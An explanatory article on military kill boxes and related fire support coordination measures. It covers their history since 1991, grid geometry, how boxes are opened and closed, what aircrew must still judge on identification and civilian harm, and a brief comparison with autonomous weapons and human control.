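# Kill boxes, engagement zones and autonomous weapons: authorising strikes by area and time

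## What is a kill box, and what does opening one permit?

A kill box is a three-dimensional block of ground and airspace that a commander opens for a set period. During that period, aircraft, and sometimes artillery, may attack surface targets inside it without clearing each attack with that commander. Armed forces use kill boxes mainly for air interdiction, attacking enemy forces and supplies before they can reach the fight. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the term to grids that planners in South Korea and West Germany drew up in the late 1970s.

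Suppose a land commander expects enemy supply trucks to cross open country well ahead of the nearest friendly troops. The commander's staff marks off a square ten nautical miles on a side, sets an altitude band above it and opens the box from two o'clock until four. The staff tells the artillery, the neighbouring units and the headquarters that runs the air campaign. That headquarters sends a pilot into the box, who at twenty to three finds a column of trucks with two armoured vehicles, concludes that they belong to the enemy and bombs them. The pilot does not call the land commander for permission, and no controller on the ground directs the attack. Once the box closes at four, the same attack would need fresh coordination.

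When the staff opened the box, nobody knew which vehicles, if any, would enter it. The staff had determined the place, the hours and whether friendly units would be in the way. Whoever was flying there would choose the target.

### Permissive and restrictive measures

Kill boxes are one kind of fire support coordination measure. These measures are lines and areas on the map that permit or restrict fire, so that forces can attack quickly without hitting their own side. The standard American definitions are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), number 3-09 in the series of manuals that guide the US services when they fight together. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, still lists the manual but gives no edition date. An article in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2025) defines one of the measures, the coordinated fire line,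 in nearly the same words. The manual is official advice, and the commander's judgement takes precedence over it.

All these measures help coordinate fire with the movements of friendly forces. An artillery shell may climb through airspace that friendly aircraft are using, and a bomb may fall where a friendly patrol has just arrived. Before firing, a unit therefore needs a coordination clearance, which confirms that fire at that place and time will not endinger or obstruct its own side. Getting clearance takes time, and a target such as a truck column may be gone before it comes. A permissive measure gives clearance in advance, for a whole area or for everything beyond a line. A restrictive measure requires the unit to request clearance first, or forbids it to fire at all.

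The Joint Chiefs of Staff list five permissive measures: the kill box, the free-fire area, the fire support coordination line, the coordinated fire line and the battlefield coordination line, which only the Marine Corps uses. The restrictive measures include the no-fire area, the restrictive fire area and the airspace coordination area, which is a block of airspace where friendly aircraft are reasonably safe from friendly guns. The table gives the six measures that come up most often in arguments about firing by area.

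| Measure | Who establishes it | What it permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill box | A supported component commander, in consultation with the other commanders affected | Lethal attack on surface targets, with no further coordination with that commander and no terminal attack control | Entry by aircraft and ground forces that are not taking part; fire that breaks the box's own restrictions |
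| Free-fire area | The commander with authority over the area, usually at division level or higher | Fire by any weapon system, with no additional coordination with the establishing headquarters; aircraft may also jettison munitions there | Nothing beyond what the law of war and the rules of engagement already forbid |
| Fire support coordination line | The land or amphibious force commander, within that force's boundaries | Rapid attack on surface targets beyond the line, after coordination with the commanders affected | Attack short of the line before coordination with the establishing commander; attack beyond it with harmful effects on or behind the line |
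| Coordinated fire line | Usually a brigade or division commander, sometimes a manoeuvre battalion | Conventional surface-to-surface fire beyond the line at any time, within the establishing headquarters' boundaries | Firing through airspace before coordinating its use; the line gives aircraft no permission to attack |
| No-fire area | A unit of any size | Fire that the establishing headquarters approves for a particular mission; minimal force in reply to an enemy who attacks from inside, if the engaged commander needs immediate protection | All other fire into the area, and fire whose effects reach into it |
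| Restrictive fire area | Usually a manoeuvre battalion or a higher command | Fire that keeps within stated restrictions | Fire that exceeds the restrictions, without coordination with the establishing headquarters |

A "component" here is the land, air, maritime or special operations part of a joint force, and the "supported" commander is the one the others are helping. The rank needed to set a measure depends on what the measure does. A unit of any size may declare a no-fire area, because restricting fire has only a local effect. A free-fire area usually needs a division commander, because opening ground to every weapon in the force requires authority over all of that ground.

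The fire support coordination line is only weakly permissive, because forces attacking beyond it must still coordinate with affected commanders. The manual is inconsistent about how strong this duty is. Its glossary requires coordination before the attack, while its diagram of the line requires attackers to "inform" affected commanders. The commander who drew the line controls or coordinates all attacks on surface targets short of it, so air commanders regard the near side as restricted ground.

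### What opening the box changes

Kill boxes matter most short of the fire support coordination line. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the commander who set the line must approve air strikes short of it in near real time, even those planned beforehand. A kill box or another permissive measure suspends this requirement. Kill boxes are needed more when a commander draws the line too far forward. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020) gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. The line lay well beyond artillery range, and aircraft could attack the ground between the limit of that range and the line only through slow procedures, so enemy forces found sanctuary there.

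Opening a box removes the need to request two permissions. One is the coordination clearance from the commander who opened it, which the staffs have already given for the whole block and the whole period. Fillman and DeFore describe the box as representing coordination that the parts of the force have already completed, so that a crew can act on a target at once.

The other is terminal attack control, a controller's permission for an aircraft to release weapons on a particular attack near friendly troops. In close air support, where aircraft strike enemies near friendly soldiers, the ground commander holds the authority to release weapons and usually entrusts it only to trained controllers. Interdiction targets are far enough away that nobody needs to fit each sortie into the movements of friendly troops, which is why this control is dropped. According to the U.S. Air Force, commanders may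 delegate release authority in interdiction to the aircrew, who use their weapons under the rules of engagement and the theatre's standards for identifying targets, with no additional clearance.

Both permissions chiefly protect the attacker's own side by keeping bombs off friendly patrols and shells away from friendly aircraft. They don't establish whether the trucks are military, and they don't give anyone the authority to order an attack on them, which soldiers call target engagement authority. The joint force commander holds that authority and may delegate it to subordinates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that in some instances a single aircrew could hold it and carry out every step from finding a target to assessing the damage. The manual calls a kill box "a measure, not a mission". It provides coordination, but a pilot in an open box still needs authority to attack from the chain of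 command.

An open kill box also restricts who may enter. The U.S. Air Force requires all components to coordinate with the air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and tasks the air campaign, before they enter a kill box or engage targets in it. The centre then tasks aircraft to attack there without further coordination with the other components. The box's airspace restrictions keep uninvolved aircraft out, and its ground restrictions keep friendly units from driving into an area where pilots expect to find only the enemy. The freedom to attack depends on these restrictions, because a crew can do without a last-minute check for friendly troops only if those troops have stayed away. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore describe the kill box as having both permissive and restrictive attributes, although they class it as permissive.

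A commander can also place restrictive measures inside a kill box, and these always take priority over it. If a hospital stood inside the ten-mile square, the staff could draw a no-fire area around it, and that prohibition would still apply after the box opened. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staffs to review the no-strike list, which records places and objects with protected status, and to build suitable coordination measures from it for every fire plan. They warn that failing to do so may kill or injure civilians. These measures protect civilians only where the staff knows in advance what to protect, so they cannot cover a bus that has not yet set out.

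### Blue boxes and purple boxes

Aircraft and artillery can attack the same ground only if something keeps the shells away from the aircraft. In 2005, the first manual common to all the American services introduced two kinds of kill box to deal with this. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), an article by doctrine specialists from the centre that produced the manual, defines both.

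A blue kill box permits air-to-surface attack without further coordination with the headquarters that established the box. Artillery does not have this permission, so pilots can use the airspace inside the box without expecting friendly shells to pass through it.

A purple kill box allows both air attack and indirect fire from the surface, meaning fire from guns, rockets or mortars whose crews need not see the target. Pilots and gunners can attack without further coordination with the headquarters that established the box. Planners usually separate the aircraft from the surface fire by height. For example, the aircraft might stay above 15,000 feet while the gunners choose trajectories that peak well below that. This restriction takes away some of the pilots' freedom to descend for a closer look.

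The 2019 joint manual makes the same distinction but does not define the colours. It states that a kill box combining air attack with surface fire will have "appropriate restrictions" to separate the aircraft from the shells. It uses the word "purple" once, in a comparison with the Marines' battlefield coordination line, beyond which Marine aircraft and artillery may both strike without asking the ground commander whose area contains the targets. The planning detail is in *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), a restricted manual from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), which writes procedures for all the services.

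The colour of a kill box indicates which weapons crews and gunners may use there and how they are to keep clear of each other, but not what they may target.

### The limits that remain

These measures permit less than their names suggest. "Free-fire area" sounds like ground where a soldier may shoot at anything, and "kill box" like a space where everything present is meant to die. Neuenswander and colleagues record that participants in the discussions after the 2003 invasion of Iraq thought "kill box" too barbaric and wanted another term, but the working groups kept it.

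The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that designating a kill box, free-fire area, coordinated fire line or battlefield coordination line is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". To fire indiscriminately is to attack without directing the fire at a particular military target. For the fire support coordination line, they caution instead that drawing it does not create a free-fire area on the far side. Since even a free-fire area does not authorise indiscriminate fire, drawing this line can hardly do so.

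Attacks in all these areas remain subject to the law of war and to the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. The manuals use "should" comply for fires in a kill box and "must" comply for fires beyond the Marines' line. This can make little difference, because the law of war binds the crew regardless of a manual's wording.

A more serious difficulty is that the box itself cannot meet the standard stated in the warning. Its coordinates, altitudes and hours apply equally to a tank and a farmer's lorry. In a kill box, the crew must tell them apart, using the rules of engagement and whatever their sensors show.

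### Do allies define these measures differently?

NATO's (2015) fire support doctrine uses much the same vocabulary as the American manual. Its fire support coordination measures include the fire support coordination line, the coordinated fire line, the free-fire area and the no-fire area, and it too divides measures into permissive and restrictive. The main difference is that it lists the kill box, which it calls a "surface kill box", not with these measures but among the airspace control means, along with air routes and the weapon engagement zone.

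American forces once treated it in a similar way. Neuenswander and colleagues recall that kill boxes in the 1991 Gulf War served primarily as airspace measures, separating and controlling aircraft on interdiction missions, and that the 2005 manual was the first to identify them as fire support coordination measures. The present American definition combines the two, with a fire support measure for the ground and an airspace measure for the air above it. In a planning memorandum of May 2025, ALSSA (2025) was considering whether to merge its kill box manual into the one on airspace control.

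The classification matters because an airspace measure sets who may fly where, while a fire support measure sets who may attack what without asking. Officers from two armies could agree on the corners of a box and still disagree on whether opening it permits such attacks. Colours can also mislead. Neuenswander and colleagues report that in 2008 US forces in Korea had their own system of layered areas, in which each colour stood for a band of altitude rather than a mix of weapons.

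### From the kill box to the autonomous weapon

Opening a kill box is a form of pre-delegation, because a commander permits strikes before anyone knows the particular target. A commander can give the same advance permission when a machine replaces the crew.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. It strikes when its sensor readings match its target profile, the set of readings, such as a radar signal or a vehicle's shape, that represents the intended kind of target. For example, it might circle over a fixed area for two hours and dive on any radar whose signal fits the profile. The person who activated it would know the area, the period and the profile, but might not know which radar it would hit, or whether it would hit one.

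Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough knowledge, judgement and power to intervene in each use of force. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about what counts as enough.

The two cases look alike because in each, someone sets a boundary in space and time, and force is then used inside it against targets that this person never saw. A defender of autonomous weapons can argue that commanders have long controlled force through boundaries, and that confining an autonomous weapon to an area and a period is no different. A critic can answer that the boundary was never the only control, because a pilot in a kill box still looks at the trucks before bombing them. If the critic is right, a commander who sends a machine into the same square for the same two hours has removed the person who looked, and must show what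 replaces that check. They disagree about whether setting the boundaries is itself enough human control over the use of force.

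## How did kill boxes develop, and how is one opened, tracked and closed?

The kill box began as a named square on a map, and the advance permission to attack came later. The planners who drew the first grids in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s wanted a quick way to control airspace, according to Fillman and DeFore. They used the squares to coordinate attacks by bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery. Over the next forty years American forces changed the size of the squares, what it meant to open one and how they announced it, but their software did not always reflect these changes.

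### Kill boxes and killer scouts in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, air commanders laid a grid over Kuwait and southern Iraq and used its squares to direct attacks on Iraqi ground forces beyond the fire support coordination line. Neuenswander and colleagues describe the squares as "30 degree by 30 degree grids", but they must mean 30 minutes of arc, or half a degree, because they give the length of a square as 30 nautical miles and a minute of latitude is about one nautical mile.

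Accounts of the war disagree about the size of the boxes. Mark Welsh, an F-16 pilot who flew over them, wrote in *Day of the Killer Scouts* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1993) that each covered 900 square nautical miles, which matches a 30-mile square. According to a later article in the same magazine, planners divided 30-mile blocks into kill boxes of 15 miles by 15. The 388th Fighter Wing's history of its part in the war describes "twenty-mile grids". The basic square more likely measured 30 miles on each side, because Welsh was writing two years after the events and agrees with the doctrine specialists, though planners may well have split it.

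Even when pilots knew which square to fly to, they struggled to find targets in it. Welsh recounts that on 3 February 1991, pilots of the 388th returned from attacking the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite ground force, certain that they had bombed empty revetments, the banked-earth shelters in which the Iraqis parked their vehicles. Cloud had hidden the ground until the pilots were already diving. The assigned targets looked exactly like the other armoured formations around them, and so many aircraft were queuing for the area that nobody could stay to check. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who was directing the planning, could have let the pilots fly lower, but he was not prepared to lose more aircraft.

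Instead Glosson posted experienced F-16 pilots over particular boxes for an hour at a time. These "killer scouts" flew their first missions the next morning. A scout checked the target on each arriving flight's orders. If the target was good, he cleared the fighters to attack. If the Iraqis had moved, he sent the fighters to a backup target. Scouts usually stayed between 15,000 and 30,000 feet and used binoculars to tell real vehicles from decoys. In one two-hour period, 120 aircraft hit targets under the scouts' control. Glosson later said the scouts had made the F-16 force three or four times as effective, though he was judging a scheme he had started.

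The scouts also kept information about each box up to date. A pair leaving for fuel briefed the pair replacing it on targets and threats before handing over the area. These updates mattered more once the ground offensive began, because army units could advance up to twenty miles in an hour. Welsh points out that fighters that had taken off an hour earlier could arrive over a target area that friendly troops now occupied. The scouts and the other airborne controllers had to know where those troops were, and the fighters could not bomb if there was any doubt.

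### From place name to permission

Forces kept the 30-minute squares in Kosovo and in the first operations in Afghanistan. In 2002, while preparing for the invasion of Iraq, the air headquarters for the Middle East wrote new procedures for them. According to Neuenswander and colleagues, it began calling every square in the theatre a kill box, whether or not anyone meant to attack there, and divided each square into nine "keypads" of 10 by 10 nautical miles.

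Opening a box under these procedures meant something narrower than it does today. While a box was open, the land force would not fire artillery or rockets into it above an agreed altitude, which kept them away from aircraft on interdiction missions. When a box was not open, anyone could use it for any kind of activity, so a controller might tell a crew to "proceed to kill box 18I for refueling".

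The term had come to mean both an area and permission to strike in it. Fillman and DeFore add that the killboxes of 2001 to 2003, then spelt as one word, implied no prior coordination between the parts of the force. They also did not appear on the airspace control order, the published order listing which airspace measures are in effect, where and when. A pilot who heard a box's name therefore could not infer that anybody had cleared the ground below.

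Officers who reviewed the invasion recommended separating the two meanings, and the 2005 manual did so. It made the kill box a fire support coordination measure, and aircraft were to go to one only for interdiction. For every other purpose, controllers were to use the name of the map cell, so the tanker crew would now go to "cell 18I".

A rival scheme nearly replaced the term "kill box". In February 2005 the Pentagon's operational test office began a series of trials on kill box procedures, and over several years the test team developed the "joint fires area", which had no blue or purple types. Neuenswander and colleagues attribute about 85 per cent of its draft manual to the 2005 kill box manual. The scheme needed new software that its developers did not expect to release until 2009. In May 2008 the officers revising the kill box manual declined to base their procedures on untried software.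 They borrowed some of the scheme's practices but kept the old name and colours. The revised manual of 2009 also added a kill box coordinator and adopted a new worldwide grid.

### The worldwide grid and its geometry

Until then each theatre command had its own grid, and the grids were incompatible. In a war that crossed the border between two commands, neighbouring forces could have used different names for the same ground. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the armed forces, developed a common system with the services in 2005. According to Nault's *NGA Introduces Global Area Reference System*, the services and commands supported it unanimously, and it was approved that December.

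The Global Area Reference System divides the world into cells of 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude. Three digits number the columns eastward from the 180th meridian, and two letters mark the rows northward from the South Pole. A sixth character identifies one of four quadrants in the cell, and a seventh identifies one of nine keypads in the quadrant, numbered like the buttons on a telephone. In Nault's diagram, 006AG39 means column 6, row AG, quadrant 3, keypad 9. Seven characters are quicker to send than a string of latitudes and longitudes, and they take up less of a crowded data link.

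Nault gives the size of a cell as about 900 square nautical miles at the equator. Cells get smaller towards the poles because the meridians converge. At 33 degrees north, close to the latitude of Baghdad, 30 minutes of latitude measure about 55.6 kilometres. The width of 30 minutes of longitude is roughly that length multiplied by the cosine of the latitude, 55.6 × 0.839, or about 46.6 kilometres. The cell covers about 2,590 square kilometres, about the area of Luxembourg, and contains 36 keypads of about 72 square kilometres each.

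| Area | Sides in minutes of arc | Square nautical miles at the equator | Square nautical miles at 33°N | Square kilometres at 33°N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell, the same size as a kill box of 2002–03 | 30 × 30 | 900 | 755 | 2,590 |
| Quadrant | 15 × 15 | 225 | 189 | 647 |
| Keypad of 2002–03 | 10 × 10 | 100 | 84 | 288 |
| Keypad in the present system | 5 × 5 | 25 | 21 | 72 |

The "10 by 10" keypads of the Iraq invasion were thus only about 8.4 nautical miles wide at this latitude. They had four times the area of today's keypads, which could mislead anyone comparing orders from the two periods.

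The smallest unit, the keypad, can mark the edge of a kill box but is far too big to use for choosing what a bomb should hit. Nault cautions that the system is for managing the battle space, not for navigation or targeting.

### Opening a box

Suppose the land commander who expected the supply trucks wants the box in central Iraq, at 33 degrees north and short of the fire support coordination line, open from two until four in the afternoon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe most of the steps that follow, and expect staffs to identify the need for a kill box during normal planning and targeting. The commander, or staff authorised to act for the commander, then approves the box. Since kill boxes belong to supported component commanders, a battalion that wants one has to request it through the chain of command.

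The commander then consults superiors, subordinates, supporting forces and anyone else the box will affect. In this case that would include the neighbouring division, the artillery, the air headquarters and special operations forces, who may have a team hidden in the square. The staff is looking for people who already have plans for the square, because those people must either change their plans or get the box moved.

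Then the staff fixes the boundary. Under the 2005 manual, a box could follow the reference grid, clear terrain features, map coordinates or a radius around a point. On the grid, a two-by-two block of keypads would measure 10 nautical miles from south to north and 8.4 across, so a staff that needed the full 10 miles in width would have to add a third column or use coordinates. A grid box is easy to name over the radio, but its edges don't follow roads or rivers. The Joint Chiefs prefer that several other measures, including the fire support coordination line, follow recognisable terrain.

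The staff also sets the box's altitudes. The component commander can establish the part of the box on the ground, but the airspace above it normally needs approval from a second authority. According to *Airspace as a Weapon* (2024), the Army Joint Support Team's guide for US Army commanders, subordinate headquarters nominate airspace measures, and their component's headquarters forwards them to the airspace control authority, the commander who runs the airspace system for the whole force. That authority reconciles competing requests and publishes the result in the airspace control order.

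Many forces also use a coordinating altitude to divide airspace between two controlling agencies. Short of the fire support coordination line, an air support operations centre normally directs aircraft up to that height, and other controllers take over above it. If the box in Iraq extended across the coordinating altitude, both sets of controllers would have to know when it opened.

Military maps and orders give effective times as date-time groups, usually in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which the letter Z denotes. The Joint Chiefs' sample map labels a free-fire area "080800-081600ZAUG", which means 08:00 to 16:00 UTC on 8 August. Iraq is three hours ahead of UTC, so a box open there from 14:00 to 16:00 local time would run from 1100Z to 1300Z. Anyone who read those figures as local time would think the box opened at 11:00.

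The staff uses the no-strike list to draw no-fire areas inside the box, each defined by grid squares or a radius around a point. Each area has its own effective time. If the area around a hospital expired at 3:30 and the kill box stayed open until 4:00, the hospital would be unmarked for the last half-hour, although the law would still protect it.

All this has to fit a planning timetable. The Army Joint Support Team puts the normal cycle for the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft their missions for a day, at 72 to 96 hours. A box that went through the whole cycle would be based on a three- or four-day-old forecast of where the trucks would be. Headquarters can instead update the orders. Fillman and DeFore note that in past large-scale operations, headquarters may have updated the airspace control order up to twelve times a day during the opening phase. The kill box manual contains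 other options for targets that leave no time even for an update.

Once the box is open, a controller can send aircraft to it. The U.S. Air Force describes crews who take off with no fixed target and wait on airborne alert until a controller directs them to a target, area or kill box. They receive a list of priorities before take-off or in flight. Their printed orders may be several hours old by the time they arrive. Under Air Force doctrine, controllers should give these crews the latest positions of special operations and other ground forces, along with the current no-strike list.

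### A term the software did not contain

Fillman and DeFore think every kill box should appear on the airspace control order or an update to it, because otherwise it is very hard to be sure that everyone knows the box exists. For about fifteen years, the official manual called for something the software could not do.

The fault came to light after the Army's and Air Force's doctrine centres asked in 2020 for the manual to specify which kind of restricted operations zone should form the airspace part of a kill box. Such a zone is airspace that a force reserves for one activity and that others need permission to enter. The choice mattered because digital fire control systems respond differently to different kinds of zone. While looking into the request, the reviewers found that the program for writing the airspace control order had no code for a kill box.

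That program was the Theater Battle Management Core System, which entered service in the Middle East air headquarters in 2001. It writes orders in a fixed message format with a set list of codes, so that other computers can read them. The 2005 manual assumed that somebody would add its new measure to the list. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which maintains the format, did so in the 2006 version by changing an old code, KILLB, to KILLBX, which stayed within the safe limit of six characters. But the agency could not make anyone adopt the new version, and the core system never used it.

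In 2007 the Air Force decided to replace the program and cut its funding to the minimum needed to keep it running. That left the program with the 2004 version of the format, which reflected doctrine from 2003, before the kill box became a fire support measure. The replacement had still not arrived in April 2022. A standing instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs required the services to use the latest format, but they had given it low priority for funding and ignored it for more than seventeen years.

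The manual's writers did not know this and kept publishing new editions without testing them on the systems in the field. Although the officers of 2008 had refused to rely on untested future software, their manual depended on an untested link to software already in use. Fillman and DeFore judge the instructions in the 2014 and 2018 editions "doctrinally correct, but tactically incorrect". An officer could follow them exactly and still be unable to enter the box in the order. Units devised their own workarounds, which defeated the manual's purpose of giving every service the same procedure.

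Because every headquarters had to use the old format, their computers could read one another's orders. The Air Land Sea Application Center, as ALSSA was then called, therefore looked for a way to express a kill box in the 2004 codes. It ran a test across the services in 2021, with live trials that December on sixteen systems and tools, including the Army's artillery computers and the E-2C Hawkeye, a Navy radar aircraft. The testers found a construction that the systems could transmit and process, and to which the artillery computers responded correctly. The construction, whose details are not public, went into the edition of the manual that ALSSA dates October 2022.

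Fillman and DeFore worked at the centre that had published the faulty editions, so their admission of error deserves some weight. The success they report is limited. The test concentrated on sending and processing the order, and it showed that a box could be sent from one computer to another. The testers found that staffs still had to keep track by hand of whether the box was open at a given moment.

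### Tracking, changing and closing a box

Staff at every level of the air-ground system must manually track the status of fires in each box and the status of its airspace. In practice, people in several headquarters each keep a record of which boxes are open and update it when they hear of a change. The records agree only if all of them hear of it.

The Army Joint Support Team distinguishes two ways of controlling airspace. Under positive control, controllers can locate and identify each aircraft electronically and talk to it continuously, so they can correct a pilot who strays. Procedural control relies on common procedures, designated airspace and published instructions, and it includes fire support coordination measures such as kill boxes. Nothing physical happens when a crew crosses the edge of a kill box, so only people who have the current boundary can observe it.

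Suppose the box in Iraq is open until four, and a friendly reconnaissance unit ahead of schedule asks to enter it at a quarter past three. The land commander decides to close the box at three. The operations staff then follows the Joint Chiefs' instructions for changing any coordination measure. It tells the coordinating sections about the change and when it will take effect, and settles with the other components any conditions the change depends on. When the order to carry out the change comes, the staff should confirm with every liaison team that the news has gone out, because sending a message does not show who has received it.

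Commanders can distribute foreseeable changes in advance. The Joint Chiefs suggest issuing a series of future fire support coordination lines marked "on order", so that a short signal brings the next one into force. Staffs can likewise prearrange the position and restrictions of a restrictive fire area and activate it on call. The same approach could help with a kill box whose closure depends on how fast the troops advance, although someone would still have to send the signal and others would have to receive it.

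If a crew learns too late that a box has opened, it may ask for a clearance it does not need and lose the trucks, but if it learns too late that a box has closed, it may attack ground where friendly troops now believe they are safe. Late news of a no-fire area that the staff adds while the box is open carries a similar risk, though the people in danger may be civilians. An early closure therefore needs positive confirmation, while confirmation of a late opening can usually wait.

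Closing the box at the planned time is simpler, because the permission lapses at four and everyone with the right hours already knows that. Closing it early, at three, means correcting a time people have already written down. The airspace control order is updated every two hours, so the change might not be published before four and would have to be sent by voice or data link. A pilot who took off at one with the original hours and misses the call will still have a kneeboard that lists the box as open until four.

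## What must the crew still decide inside an open kill box?

A pilot can tell from the hours on a kneeboard that friendly forces have agreed to attacks in the square until four, but not whether anyone has authorised an attack on the trucks below or whether the trucks are military. People often use "authority to strike" to cover a coordination clearance, target engagement authority and a judgement about the particular object, though different people supply these at different times.

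### What "authority to strike" runs together

Opening the box gives only coordination clearance in advance. A staff can clear a whole block for two hours without knowing anything about the trucks, because the clearance concerns only its own side.

Target engagement authority comes from the joint force commander, who may delegate it down to a single aircrew. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the commander uses rules of engagement and special instructions, which are detailed orders for a particular operation, to tell the force what it may attack. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, quotes the official definition of rules of engagement, which covers decisions to continue an engagement as well as to start one. A crew that had good grounds to begin an attack may therefore have to break it off. The standing American rules are secret, so outsiders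 cannot read the standard a crew has to meet.

Before anyone has seen a target, a commander can grant this authority by describing the kinds of target that qualify, such as enemy supply vehicles.

Inside an open kill box, the crew must still decide whether a particular object is a lawful target and worth attacking now. A commander can limit that judgement with rules and priorities but cannot make it in advance, because it depends on facts that do not exist until, for example, trucks drive into the box.

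### Does opening the box authorise the attack?

The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Kill Box* (2009), an earlier edition of the services' common manual, states that authority to engage "is not automatically granted by the establishment of a kill box", though some accounts say it is. Crews receive that authority through ordinary mission orders. They also remain responsible for target priorities, identification, estimates of civilian harm and the rules of engagement.

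ALSSA's 2022 edition is restricted, so the public cannot check whether it keeps this sentence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2019 joint manual has no equally blunt denial, but it treats the kill box as a coordination measure and separately traces the authority to engage to the joint force commander. Neither the 2009 manual nor the joint one supports the claim that the box itself gives that authority.

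A crew on an interdiction mission can easily make this mistake, because it usually arrives with both permissions. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the air component commander or an authorised part of the air control system delegates release authority beyond the fire support coordination line. Short of the line, in a kill box for example, the air support operations centre normally handles the delegation with the air operations centre. The crew may learn in a single radio call that the box is open and that they are free to release weapons.

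The difference matters for aircraft in the area for another purpose. The Air Land Sea Application Center barred aircraft not assigned to an active box from flying through it or dropping weapons into it, unless their crews arranged it with the kill box coordinator. A fighter pilot on the way to another mission might see the trucks, know that the box was open and still have no authority to bomb them.

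### A sortie through the open box

Suppose two fighters are flying armed reconnaissance over central Iraq, looking for targets of opportunity in the ten-mile square from the earlier example, which is open from two until four. American airmen divide such an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that all six steps may take minutes, while planned targeting takes days, but they keep the same requirements for identifying and validating the target.

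At half past two, before entering, the crews call the kill box coordinator. The Air Land Sea Application Center assigned each box a coordinator to keep aircraft apart, direct attacks and report damage, and expected most of this control to be by voice. The crews need to confirm that the box is still open and find out which altitudes they may use, where the no-fire areas are and what the land commander most wants destroyed. If they cannot get current information, they have good reason to stay outside.

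**Find.** At twenty to three, the lead crew's sensor shows a dozen warm shapes moving along a road. The crew doesn't yet know what they are. It must check that they are inside the box and outside every no-fire area, and then look more closely. If the road runs past the hospital that the staff has marked, the crew may have to hold fire whatever they turn out to be.

**Fix.** The crew now has to locate the vehicles precisely and identify them. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's scheme, identification starts by sorting detected objects broadly into friend, enemy, neutral or unknown. Friendly ground units should be absent from the kill box. Under the 2009 manual, if a patrol or special forces team had to remain inside, it needed a no-fire area around it, or the commander had to cancel the box. A crew with up-to-date information can therefore usually rule out "friend". It cannot conclude "enemy" from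 that, because the order to stay out binds only friendly forces, and a local lorry driver does not know that the box exists.

Before attacking, the crew needs positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the vehicles are a lawful military target. It might recognise them by eye or from the signals they emit. Friend-or-foe equipment is less useful because neither a civilian lorry nor an enemy truck will respond to its signal. Thermal imagers work at night and through much bad weather, but around dusk and dawn neighbouring objects can be hard to tell apart because their temperatures are similar. The Joint Chiefs advise caution in relying on thermal images alone.

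The two armoured vehicles in the column are strong evidence of a military convoy, but three lorries at the back could belong to a merchant who joined because he thought it would be safer. The joint force commander sets identification requirements for each type of aircraft and mission, and may loosen or tighten the criteria for calling something an enemy. Looser criteria permit more attacks without making the sensor more accurate.

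The crew may also rely on what others see. The U.S. Air Force notes that a crew with delegated release authority can still get help from special forces and from radar or reconnaissance aircraft. A drone operator who has followed a column of vehicles from a depot may know far more about it than a pilot who has watched it for three minutes. But if the operator has misidentified the column, the pilot may be unable to tell. The pilot must at least confirm that they are both looking at the same vehicles.

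**Track.** The trucks keep moving while the crew decides. At 40 kilometres an hour, a column would cross a box ten nautical miles wide in about 28 minutes, or reach the edge from the middle in about 14. Once the trucks leave the box, the advance clearance no longer covers an attack on them, so the crew would have to coordinate a strike outside the box or let them go.

Losing sight of the column is a more serious problem. If cloud hides the road for five minutes and the crew then finds a line of trucks further along, it must establish that they are the same trucks. If it cannot, it must identify them as it would a new target.

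**Target.** A lawful target may still be the wrong one to attack. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, validation includes checking that the target still serves the commander's objectives, that its location is accurate and that the attack will not disrupt other friendly operations. The crew has to compare the column with the land commander's priorities, because two fighters carry only a few bombs and artillery vehicles might rank higher than supply trucks. Commanders also keep a restricted target list of valid military targets that crews may attack only under certain conditions. Fuel tankers might be on it if the land commander wanted to capture enemy fuel for the advance.

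The crew must then estimate the harm to civilians. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths and damage are excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. It also requires feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Commanders may set a stricter limit, for example in a counterinsurgency, where civilian deaths can turn the population towards the enemy.

Suppose the column stops beside a roadside market. The armoured vehicles are still military targets, but the expected harm to civilians is now much higher. The crew could wait for the column to drive on, use a smaller warhead, change the fuze setting, approach from another heading or aim to one side of the target. If none of these brought the expected harm within the limits, the crew would have to hold fire, even with clearance, authority and a positively identified target.

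**Engage.** The lead pilot confirms that the second aircraft is clear and begins the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require identification before and during an engagement, and continuous attention to where friendly forces are. In a purple kill box, the pilot must also keep to the altitudes that separate aircraft from artillery shells. The pilot would have reason to break off if, late in the run, a bus pulled out to overtake the trucks or the coordinator called that the land commander was closing the box early.

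**Assess.** After the bombs hit, the crew reports what it destroyed and whether the weapons worked as intended. The coordinator or a headquarters may use this report to recommend another attack. The reasons for the first attack do not justify a second, because the scene has changed. The armoured vehicles may be burning, the drivers may have fled and villagers may be pulling people from the wreckage. The crew must also check that the box is still open.

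If someone alleges that a strike killed civilians, the joint manual calls for the staff to track the allegation and assess its credibility. The component that carried out the strike then assesses credible allegations further, which can lead to a legal investigation. The component may have little evidence beyond the aircraft's recordings and the crew's account, because no controller on the ground directed the attack.

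A crew may be responsible under doctrine for all these judgements and still be unable to make them well. The F-16 pilots of February 1991 had clearance and authority, and returned convinced they had bombed empty shelters. Cloud, height, speed and low fuel reduce what a crew can find out. The only safeguard then is the crew's willingness to treat "unknown" as a reason not to attack.

### Who decides in other kinds of attack?

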